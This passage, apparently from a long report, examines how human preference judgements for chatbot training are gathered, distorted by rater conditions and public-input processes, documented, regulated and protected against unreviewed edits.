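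Accuracy gets less attention than the guidance implies. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that other teams do. If no other team grades accuracy, or if those grades carry little weight in training, training could favor a false answer in the approved style over a true one that is clumsily written.

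One contractor, who earns more than $50 an hour, said that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. If the guidelines favoured warmth for half a project and restraint for the other half, and raters followed them 90% of the time, the sympathetic reply would win 90% of comparisons in the first half and 10% in the second. A reward model trained on both halves would score the two replies equally, and the raters would look undecided even though they had mostly done as OpenAI asked. A provenance record that included the version of the guidelines would show the cause.

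### What the contractors can see

The contractors do not see usernames. Before a conversation reaches them, OpenAI passes it through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI admits the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little, especially from short texts. Contractors sometimes also see a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which may include where they live. In some of the conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. The guidance asks contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information.

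The filter's mistakes could affect ratings too. If it removes a town's name from a question about local schools, a rater may think that a correct mention of the town in the reply is made up. Nobody has reported such a case, but OpenAI's description of the filter makes it plausible.

404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a help page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, though many users probably never saw the page. The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and off for business and educational ones. Lily's contractors are therefore likely to see more requests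 from consumers than from businesses.

Other developers also use human review. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews conversations only from users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models. It first removes account identifiers such as email addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian account of the investigation. Meta's contractors see some users' personal information, but the company told Fortune (2025) that it limits what they see and has rules for handling it.

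### AI use and deliberate bad ratings

For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published eight days after the Lily article, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked for OpenAI on various projects, some involving more than 10,000 people. All three said reviewers may not use AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

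Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable, and also forbid Grammarly and AI translation. Checkers instead look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell suspected contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

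The secrecy makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but it leaves an innocent person with little to dispute. People who naturally write formally or work quickly could attract suspicion. The method is also better at catching AI-written critiques than AI-made ratings, because a numerical score has no writing style to examine. A contractor who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then explains the choice in their own words would be much harder to detect.

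Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes people when it confirms a case. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Neither company has published how common the practice is or what happened to the affected judgements, which stay in a dataset after a contractor is removed unless they are deleted separately.

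A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either ignored the results and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is the only direct account in this reporting of someone deliberately falsifying preference judgements, and the only evidence for it is the contractor's own statement. Cox does not say that any of this work was for OpenAI.

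An invented example suggests that the contractor may be right. Each rater in a pool has a 60% chance of preferring the sympathetic reply (A) to the brisk one (B). The model starts out giving both replies equally often, and the ratings are its only reward signal. The table shows what happens if a fifth of the raters stop reporting their own view.

| What a fifth of the raters do | A wins | Fitted gap, rA − rB | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
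|---|---|---|---|
| Report their own view | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| Choose at random | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| Pick the reply they think worse | 56% | +0.24 | 92% |
| Copy an AI that always prefers B | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

The saboteurs do limited damage because they also disagree about which reply is worse, so some of their false votes cancel out. Raters who copy the same AI reverse the result because they all make the same choice, though they may mean no harm and perhaps only want to finish a shift sooner. The last row is an extreme case, since different chatbots might give different answers, but shared errors are generally more dangerous than scattered ones. Shared errors can also be harder to notice, because a check that rewards agreement between raters will favour people who all consult the same model.

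### A survey of data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity provide the broadest evidence on the working conditions of data workers in the United States. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them, and published the results that September. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks.

The percentages describe these 160 respondents, not raters in general. People with grievances had more reason to respond, and the organisers were campaigning for better conditions. Respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and their jobs included content moderation and search rating as well as judging chatbots. Their detailed accounts of how tasks work are more useful than the percentages, because a rule that one worker describes usually applies to everyone on the project.

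Only 14% of respondents said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One GlobalLogic worker described getting almost no training and having to meet a 97% accuracy target with guidance that did not cover the range of AI responses they had to rate. Such a target may be reasonable for checking facts, but it would be odd for rating preferences, since OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about summaries only 73% of the time.

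Raters who fear removal and don't know the standard have a reason to choose what they think their colleagues or supervisors would. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and a third of those who prefer B choose A anyway. A then wins 73% of comparisons rather than 60%, and the fitted gap between A and B rises from 0.41 to 1.01. The chance that two raters agree also rises, from 52% to 61%, so the data would appear to have improved. The survey documents the uncertainty and the suspensions, but it does not show that anyone hid a preference.

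Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet average estimated times for tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and give feedback. On some projects, tasks expired when they ran over the limit, and workers went unpaid for them. The former Outlier worker also had to make a model misbehave within two hours or lose the pay for that time, which is a strong incentive to report a trivial failure as a serious one.

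Workers also avoid slow tasks. More than 60% said they escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If skipped tasks go back into the queue, the longest and hardest conversations will tend to reach raters willing to rush. Careful raters would then have less say over hard cases than over easy ones, even if every judgement were sincere.

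Training was another common complaint. Only 15% of respondents called theirs highly effective, and 36% called it ineffective. According to the report's summary, 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. But the detailed figures add up to 83%: 20% receive such tasks several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. The higher figure seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never", including people who gave no usable answer. Once a month is also a loose reading of "regularly", so the 46% who receive such tasks at least several times a week are a better measure.

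### Raters outside their expertise

Brokers advertise their workers' expertise but do not always match it to the task. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited experts and then, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Someone without a business background marked down a response by a former Outlier worker who had one. Managers advised the worker to raise their average by producing more good work instead of appealing. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* mentions workers with no medical experience who had to review videos of surgery.

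Google's contractors could previously skip a specialised response if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. In late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. These partial ratings could be useful if Google recorded which parts each rater had judged and applied the ratings only to those parts. Without such a record, a rater who understood the grammar but not the chemistry could raise the score of a well-written but incorrect answer.

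One report in the survey suggests that contractors can misjudge medical claims, though the organisers probably did not intend it to show this. A contractor in Arkansas described a response suggesting ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by certain drugs, and called the claim "completely false". Yet the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline concluded that ginkgo probably improves the condition. The response may still have overstated the benefit or failed to recommend a doctor. But a contractor who marked it down as false, while trying to protect patients, would have been teaching the model to avoid a treatment that specialists considered reasonable.

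Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member who worked on Google's models, said managers told raters who didn't know an answer to "just ask Gemini" instead of doing their own research, because the managers wanted more data. Mercor would dismiss a contractor for something similar. If Lauzon's account is right, some of the human judgements Google paid for would partly repeat its own model's answers. The effect would also be much wider than that of one contractor secretly using a chatbot, because an instruction can reach everyone on a project at once.

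The same is true of any instruction that raters are not allowed to disclose. A developer could ask them to favour one side of a political question, and the resulting dataset would look like a broad human preference for that side. Asking raters why they chose each response might uncover the instruction, but only if they felt free to mention it.

### Looking for the effect in the labels

Developers and brokers may already have the data to test some of these effects. A freelance communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and pay was withheld for work that exceeded the limit. The number of workers tripled at about the same time.

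If the broker recorded the time of each judgement and a code for each rater, it could compare ratings from before and after the cut. It would have to compare the same raters, because otherwise the effect of having less time would be mixed with that of so many new raters. Repeated items would make the comparison even better. The broker could also check whether raters began to favour shorter replies, or whichever reply appeared first.

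The broker may have little reason to run this test, since a bad result would reduce the value of data it had already sold. The laboratory would benefit more from knowing the result, but it had set the time limit.

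## Trials of choosing raters and principles by public process

Several research teams have recruited raters who together resemble a population, instead of relying on contractors who passed a vendor's tests or on whoever happens to use the product. Usually a survey company matches the panel's mix of ages, genders and other traits to the public's. Such a panel is representative only in the measured traits, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that these predict little about how one person will rate. But in Coyne's terms, a representative panel could have an authority over the developer that InstructGPT's hand-picked contractors lacked.

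### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to supply the principles for a Constitutional AI model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company's tools did not track. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this screen had produced poor data. The screen may have excluded a large part of the public, since about 42% of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, though the researchers assumed it would not bias the sample much.

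Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and required 30 votes before anyone could add one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. Moderation can also remove substantive proposals. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so, but this would be a real policy question for a model that can send email.

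Polis then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, about what a statement would score if 85% of each group agreed with it. Group A was nearly twice the size of group B, so a statement supported by 90% of A and 40% of B would win about 72% of all votes. But it would score only 0.36 and be left out.

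*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule partly answers this objection, because a majority could not impose a statement that the other opinion group opposed. But it protects only the groups that Polis finds. If 5% of each group rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily. The rule also excludes anything the two groups disagree about, and those may be the issues on which a developer most needs guidance.

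The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with their training method. The cutoff score of 0.723 resulted from that count, not from a judgment about how much agreement was enough. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

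### How the public's model differed

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
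|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from paired comparisons, made here by contract raters from Surge AI. A 22-point lead means a model wins about 53% of comparisons. The last row is "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table of results, so it is unclear which model the raters found slightly safer.

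The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, and its improvement on disability was comparatively large. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

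The public's principles could change the model only in limited ways. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human feedback, and the constitutions were used to choose between responses to the same harmful prompts. A principle about giving clear answers or accommodating disabled people therefore seems to have influenced the model only through how it handled harmful requests. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the constitution in future. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow specific principles.

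The researchers decided which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to word the principles. Anthropic kept control of its products. According to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution.

### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to collect public feedback and build it into its systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. The team's August 2025 trial used public input to revise the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

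Participants ranked responses without reading the rules. Each saw 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained the rankings. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

To find out whether people's preferences matched the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. But the rules are vague in places, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it applied them. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec.

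An average of 80% can also include a group that mostly disagrees. If 90% of participants agreed with the ranker 85% of the time, the other 10% could agree only 35% of the time and the average would still be 80%. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. A researcher couldn't read the answers of a million people, but this one recognised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

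The table shows what happened to three proposals, according to two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | It could enable individualised political targeting on a large scale |
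| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

OpenAI immediately adopted only one of these three, a clarification. The company had said that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version, with public feedback as one of the things they consider. The same post says that training can lag behind the Spec, so a model may not yet follow a new rule.

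### Criteria written by the participants

The survey also asked participants to rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and to write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal* (2026). Unlike a ranking alone, criteria show why someone preferred a response, so others can dispute the reason. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include Islamic context.

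The full dataset keeps both, and a shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. Each version distorts opinion differently.

In the full version, a criterion's contribution to a response's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The researchers showed each written-in criterion only to the person who wrote it, so it has only that person's rating. One person who gave their own idea a 10 therefore has as much influence as 16 people who gave a supplied criterion an average of 5.

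The shorter version removes most of these lone voices, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of the pool's dominant perspectives. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four chosen criteria is that the model should not express personal opinions, but another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The two are hard to reconcile, and the second would count against a response that helped a religious parent explain a different belief.

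To test the criteria, 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons and about 75% of comparisons in the crowd's combined ranking. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than any one member's. Hitzig and colleagues recommend them mainly for diagnosis and research, because a model trained to maximise the scores might learn to write long answers just to satisfy every criterion.

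### When the responses are too similar

Movva and colleagues' audit suggested that even a varied panel has little to choose between when the responses are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), using a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose between four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers picked three of the responses to express two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

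Most of the prompts concerned two differences that stand out in international surveys. One is between traditional or religious beliefs and an emphasis on reason and social change, and the other is between an emphasis on economic and physical security and an emphasis on individual autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both, but the English responses of all 21 language models in the study leaned almost entirely towards reason and autonomy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the models' responses matched 41% of people's preferences.

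That percentage is less certain than the models' lean. Each person answered about 14 prompts on these two differences, or about seven on each if evenly split. Someone who chose at random among the three contrasting responses would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, so some of the apparent variety in people's values may be chance. The main analysis also excluded every case in which a participant preferred Llama's usual answer, which leaves out some people who were content with what models already write.

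The effect on training data is easier to establish. Developers usually draw each response independently. Only 15% of sets of four responses drawn this way included a traditional one, averaged across models, which implies that about one response in 25 was traditional. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a rater who wants the reply to mention faith will usually have no such reply to choose. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

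Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes each response in a set less likely to resemble the others. In its simplest form, the developer asks one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with one that emphasised security from 30% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the extra variety affected training. They took prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset and had GPT-4o choose the response closer to a given value. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn responses beat their original versions only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on varied responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that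 varied responses let training move a model towards a chosen value, but not that users would prefer the resulting model.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The judgements come from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. A data-labelling platform hired the raters at $28 to $90 an hour, and 2,215 of them form groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers who train on the dataset can see where raters disagree, but each developer still decides what to do about it.

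### Too few people from small groups

A representative sample includes small groups in proportion to their numbers, so it can contain too few members of a group to measure that group's views reliably. In a random sample of 1,002 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample but about 31 for those ten people.

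The problem is worse when participants are spread over many prompts. In OpenAI's survey, an average of about 17 people rated the criteria for each prompt. A group that made up 5% of participants would, by chance, have no raters on about 42% of the prompts.

A developer can recruit more people from small groups and then adjust their weight in the total. About 96 people from a group are enough for a margin of error of 10 points, however small the group is. Coyne thinks giving minorities extra weight may be justified when raters provide evidence about a community or have authority of their own. But somebody has to decide which groups to measure and how much weight to give them, and in these trials the researchers made the equivalent decisions.

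### Unsafe choices and the final say

Popular choices can also be unsafe. Someone who judges one political message written for one voter may reasonably find it harmless, but a company has to consider the effects of its model writing millions of them. OpenAI points out that participants judged individual prompts without weighing these wider effects. That is a fair reason not to follow their answers automatically, and also to give participants more information and time before asking them.

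Hitzig and colleagues scored five versions of GPT-5 against the participants' criteria, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. This evidence doesn't suggest that the public is generally reckless. But the scores are averages over many prompts, so the public could still have a dangerous preference on a subject such as political targeting.

None of these trials required a developer to do what participants wanted. They therefore lacked the consent that Coyne considers necessary for authority. A company could also use a consultation to make its own decisions look more democratic than they are. A defender could reply that advice is still useful when it isn't binding. OpenAI published its participants' responses and its reasons for rejecting some proposals. Outsiders can therefore challenge its decisions, which they can't do when contract raters' instructions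 and judgements are secret.

A developer could go further without giving up its responsibility for safety. Before a survey, it could publish the limits it will not cross and commit to adopting any proposal within them that wins a stated level of support. It could also ask participants whether the proposals reflect their views. OpenAI did not ask this about its final proposals, so participants had no chance to object if the company had misunderstood them.

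## Records and access controls over preference training

Even if OpenAI had promised to adopt every proposal its survey participants supported, the participants could not have checked whether the company trained a model on the result. They would have needed to trace a judgement from the person who made it to the model that people use. The standard training file of prompts and ranked responses doesn't record enough information to do this.

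### Tracing one complaint

In a hypothetical case, users complain that a chatbot has turned cold. The old version gave a panicking user the sympathetic reply (A) 98% of the time, but the new one gives the brisk reply (B) 88% of the time. A fuller record lets the developer trace the change back from the version number.

The training log shows that the runs for both versions used the same reward signals, weights and β (0.1), and differed only in their preference data. A won 60% of the judgements in the old dataset and 45% in the new one, which is enough to explain the change under the exp(r/β) rule.

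The new dataset contains 1,000 judgements on this pair. A won 60% of the 500 made before the developer changed the rater guidelines to favour shorter replies, but only 30% of the 500 made afterwards. The change looks like the cause.

But a second broker had joined the project in the same week. Its raters made 400 of the later judgements and chose A 23% of the time. The original broker's raters made the other 100 under the same new guidelines and chose A 58% of the time, almost as often as before. The second broker's raters therefore look like the cause of the drop.

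The record of edits shows that they were not at fault. They submitted 400 judgements, of which 228 (57%) favoured A. A member of the developer's staff later decided that many of these 228 broke the new rule on length, and one evening changed 136 of them from A to B. With the original labels, A would have won 58.6% of the 1,000 judgements, and the new model would have given the sympathetic reply about 97% of the time.

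Nobody here acted in bad faith, but if the records had lacked one or two fields, the developer might have rewritten harmless guidelines or dropped a broker whose raters had done nothing wrong.

| Field in the record | What the developer could not tell without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and training run | Which data and settings to examine |
| Weight of each reward signal | Whether the judgements changed, or only their influence |
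| Aggregation rule | Whether 45% is a share of individual votes or of majority verdicts |
| Instruction version | Whether all the raters were answering the same question |
| Recruitment channel | That the two brokers' raters appeared to disagree |
| Pseudonymous rater ID | Whether many people chose B, or a few prolific ones |
| Prompt and responses, in the order shown | Whether one broker's raters saw longer sympathetic replies |
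| Judgement as submitted | What the rater actually chose |
| Later edits, with the editor and the reason | That an employee produced 136 of the votes for B |
| Time of each judgement and edit | Whether the labels changed before or after the training run |

The log gives the order of events but doesn't prove that the edits made the model's responses cold. Influence estimates could help rank the possible causes. The direct test is to restore the 136 labels, retrain the model and check whether its responses become sympathetic again.

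Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since 500 bytes of extra fields per judgement would add up to only 5 gigabytes for ten million judgements. Joining the developer's records to the broker's is harder, and a developer that wants the broker's records should require them in the contract. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until customers threatened legal or financial action, so asking for extra fields afterwards seems unlikely to succeed.

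### Documents for outsiders

A developer could publish a description of its preference data without releasing the log, and researchers have proposed several formats for this. The best known is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed for datasets of any kind. It covers a dataset's purpose, how the data was collected, who did the work and how they were paid.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) adapts the idea to human annotation, with 25 questions ranging from the design of the task to the maintenance of the dataset. A developer who completed it would publish the exact instructions, explain which perspectives it had sought or screened out, and report the platform and the pay. It would also explain how individual answers became final labels, and an honest explanation would have exposed the 136 edits.

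The framework recommends choosing annotators to suit the dataset's purpose, rather than assuming that every pool should be diverse. It accepts that a developer who aims to apply a platform's policy may want instructions that keep personal experience out of the answers. This is close to Coyne's extension model, except that the developer has to declare it.

Dataset documentation usually stops before training begins. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a document for the later stages. They argue that a fixed description is inadequate for a system that keeps learning from its users. In a Reward Report, the developer lists the measures that make up the reward, explains how it scaled them against each other, and says whether its data sources have changed. A changelog gives the reason for each update. The developer also names events that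 would reopen the report, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. A completed report for GPT-4o would have included the weight given to users' votes.

Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022 that collected users' feedback for later updates. Their work with its designers raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The example shows that the format produces good questions, but it is weaker evidence that a company under commercial pressure would answer them for every update.

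Recent system cards disclose little about raters. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card mentions human trainers, but neither passage gives the number of raters, their pay, their instructions or the rule for combining their answers. OpenAI disclosed more in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, including the labelling instructions.

The missing instructions matter most to anyone who wants to compare what raters were supposed to reward with what the model does. Lambert points out that outsiders can't do this for commercial models. They can read OpenAI's Model Spec but don't know how the company translates it into instructions for raters.

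### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main duties come from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 53*, updated to July 2026, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models need only publish the summary and have a copyright policy, unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

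Developers can show that they meet the documentation duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The Code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, whose sample description of a training process includes "a dataset of human preferences". Developers who use the form must describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data" as part of an answer with a recommended length of 300 words.

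Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see these answers. The AI Office has to request them, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The recipients must keep the answers confidential.

Companies that build on the model get less information. The minimum in the European Commission's *Annex 12* includes the "type and provenance" of the training data, but on the form, developers give provenance by ticking boxes for broad categories such as user data or private datasets from third parties. A developer could complete that field accurately without knowing who any of its raters were.

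During the drafting, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, asked for the legal name of every company involved in annotation. The final form has no field for these names. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, ODI welcomed the added detail on annotation but still wanted more about the labour behind it.

The public summary also covers preference judgements. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must include data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. However, private datasets from third parties need only a general description unless they are publicly known, and developers don't have to disclose the mix of sources. The Commission chose these limits to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's brief mention of preference data in its summary for Claude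 Opus 5 may therefore be all that the template requires.

Developers were slow to publish even these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, nearly six months after the template appeared, and none came from a major provider. Enforcement did not start until 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have another year. The AI Office can now order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

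California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data online. The law counts fine-tuning as training, and for labelled datasets it requires a description of the types of labels. A preference is a kind of label, so the law probably covers preference data. But developers don't have to say who supplied the labels. The law also has no penalties or enforcement procedure of its own, so a challenge would probably have to use California's general law against unfair business practices.

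| Requirement | Does it reach preference judgements? | Who may see the document | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation, through the Code's form or another route | Yes, as a description of methods | AI Office and national authorities, on request | AI Office |
| AI Act information for companies building on the model | Only through broad data categories and curation methods | Those companies | AI Office |
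| AI Act public summary | Yes, in general terms | Anyone | AI Office |
| California's AB 2013 | Probably, as labelled fine-tuning data | Anyone | No dedicated enforcer |

The users in the example would not have learned about the 136 edits from any of these documents. The AI Office can ask for additional information when it needs it, so it could probably demand a developer's log in an investigation, but these texts don't require developers to log individual judgements. The Code requires signatories to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release and protect them from "unintended alterations". Those safeguards apply only to the summary of the data, so the data themselves could change without breaching them.

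### Who can change what

The employee in the example could change 136 labels without anyone else's agreement. A developer can prevent this by giving the rights to edit instructions, labels and signal weights to different people, and by having its software block a change until a second person approves it.

The weights given to different training signals need at least as much protection as the raters' labels. Suppose raters prefer the sympathetic reply 60% of the time, and a second signal that rewards brevity favours the brisk reply by the same margin. With β at 0.1, the model gives each reply half the time. If someone halves the weight of the brevity signal, the model gives the sympathetic reply 88% of the time. To get the same result by altering the judgements, they would have to move the raters' split from 60% to nearly 65%. Changing the weight means editing one number and leaves the preference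 dataset untouched, so an auditor who examined only the labels would find nothing wrong.

Approval takes time, and people would probably look for ways around it if they needed it to correct every obvious mistake. A developer could let one person make a few corrections a day alone and require a second person's approval for anything larger. Changes to weights should be rare enough for someone to review each one.

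Signed dataset versions make unrecorded edits easier to detect. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and a named person signs that string with a private digital key. Changing a single label produces a different string, so the old signature no longer matches. If the training system accepts only signed files and logs the string, the developer can later confirm which labels a run used. The 136 edits would have required a new version signed by someone who vouched for them, although the signature would not show that they were correct.

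A developer could also give the string to an auditor or regulator on the day of training. The string reveals practically nothing about the judgements, but an investigator who later obtained the dataset could use it to check that the file had not changed. Internal logs alone are weaker evidence because the company under investigation controls them. The EU's form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, but no equivalent for its training data.

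Requiring approval for changes does little if employees can bypass the requirement. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's existing review process to do so. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. This account comes from xAI itself, which did not identify the person.

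The change altered Grok's prompt, not its training, so restoring the old text undid it. It was also easy to notice, because it affected replies at once and was unrelated to what users had asked. An unauthorised change to labels or weights would take effect only after the next training run, along with everything else new in that version. To undo it, the developer would have to retrain the model or return to an older one. Publishing prompts wouldn't help detect such a change.

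Access controls also do not prevent bad decisions that the company itself approves, such as OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update. They do not stop product users from voting in bad faith either, and those votes can also shift a model.

### Limits on brokers

Preference judgements may stay on a broker's systems for a week or more before the developer can protect them. The developer can require the broker to sign each weekly batch on delivery, and can refuse later changes that don't come as a new signed version. It can also require the broker to report any judgements it removed, since a broker that discards outliers without telling the developer is making a decision about aggregation. Outside auditors may need separate permission to see the data. Lambert says the default terms of broker contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing it openly.

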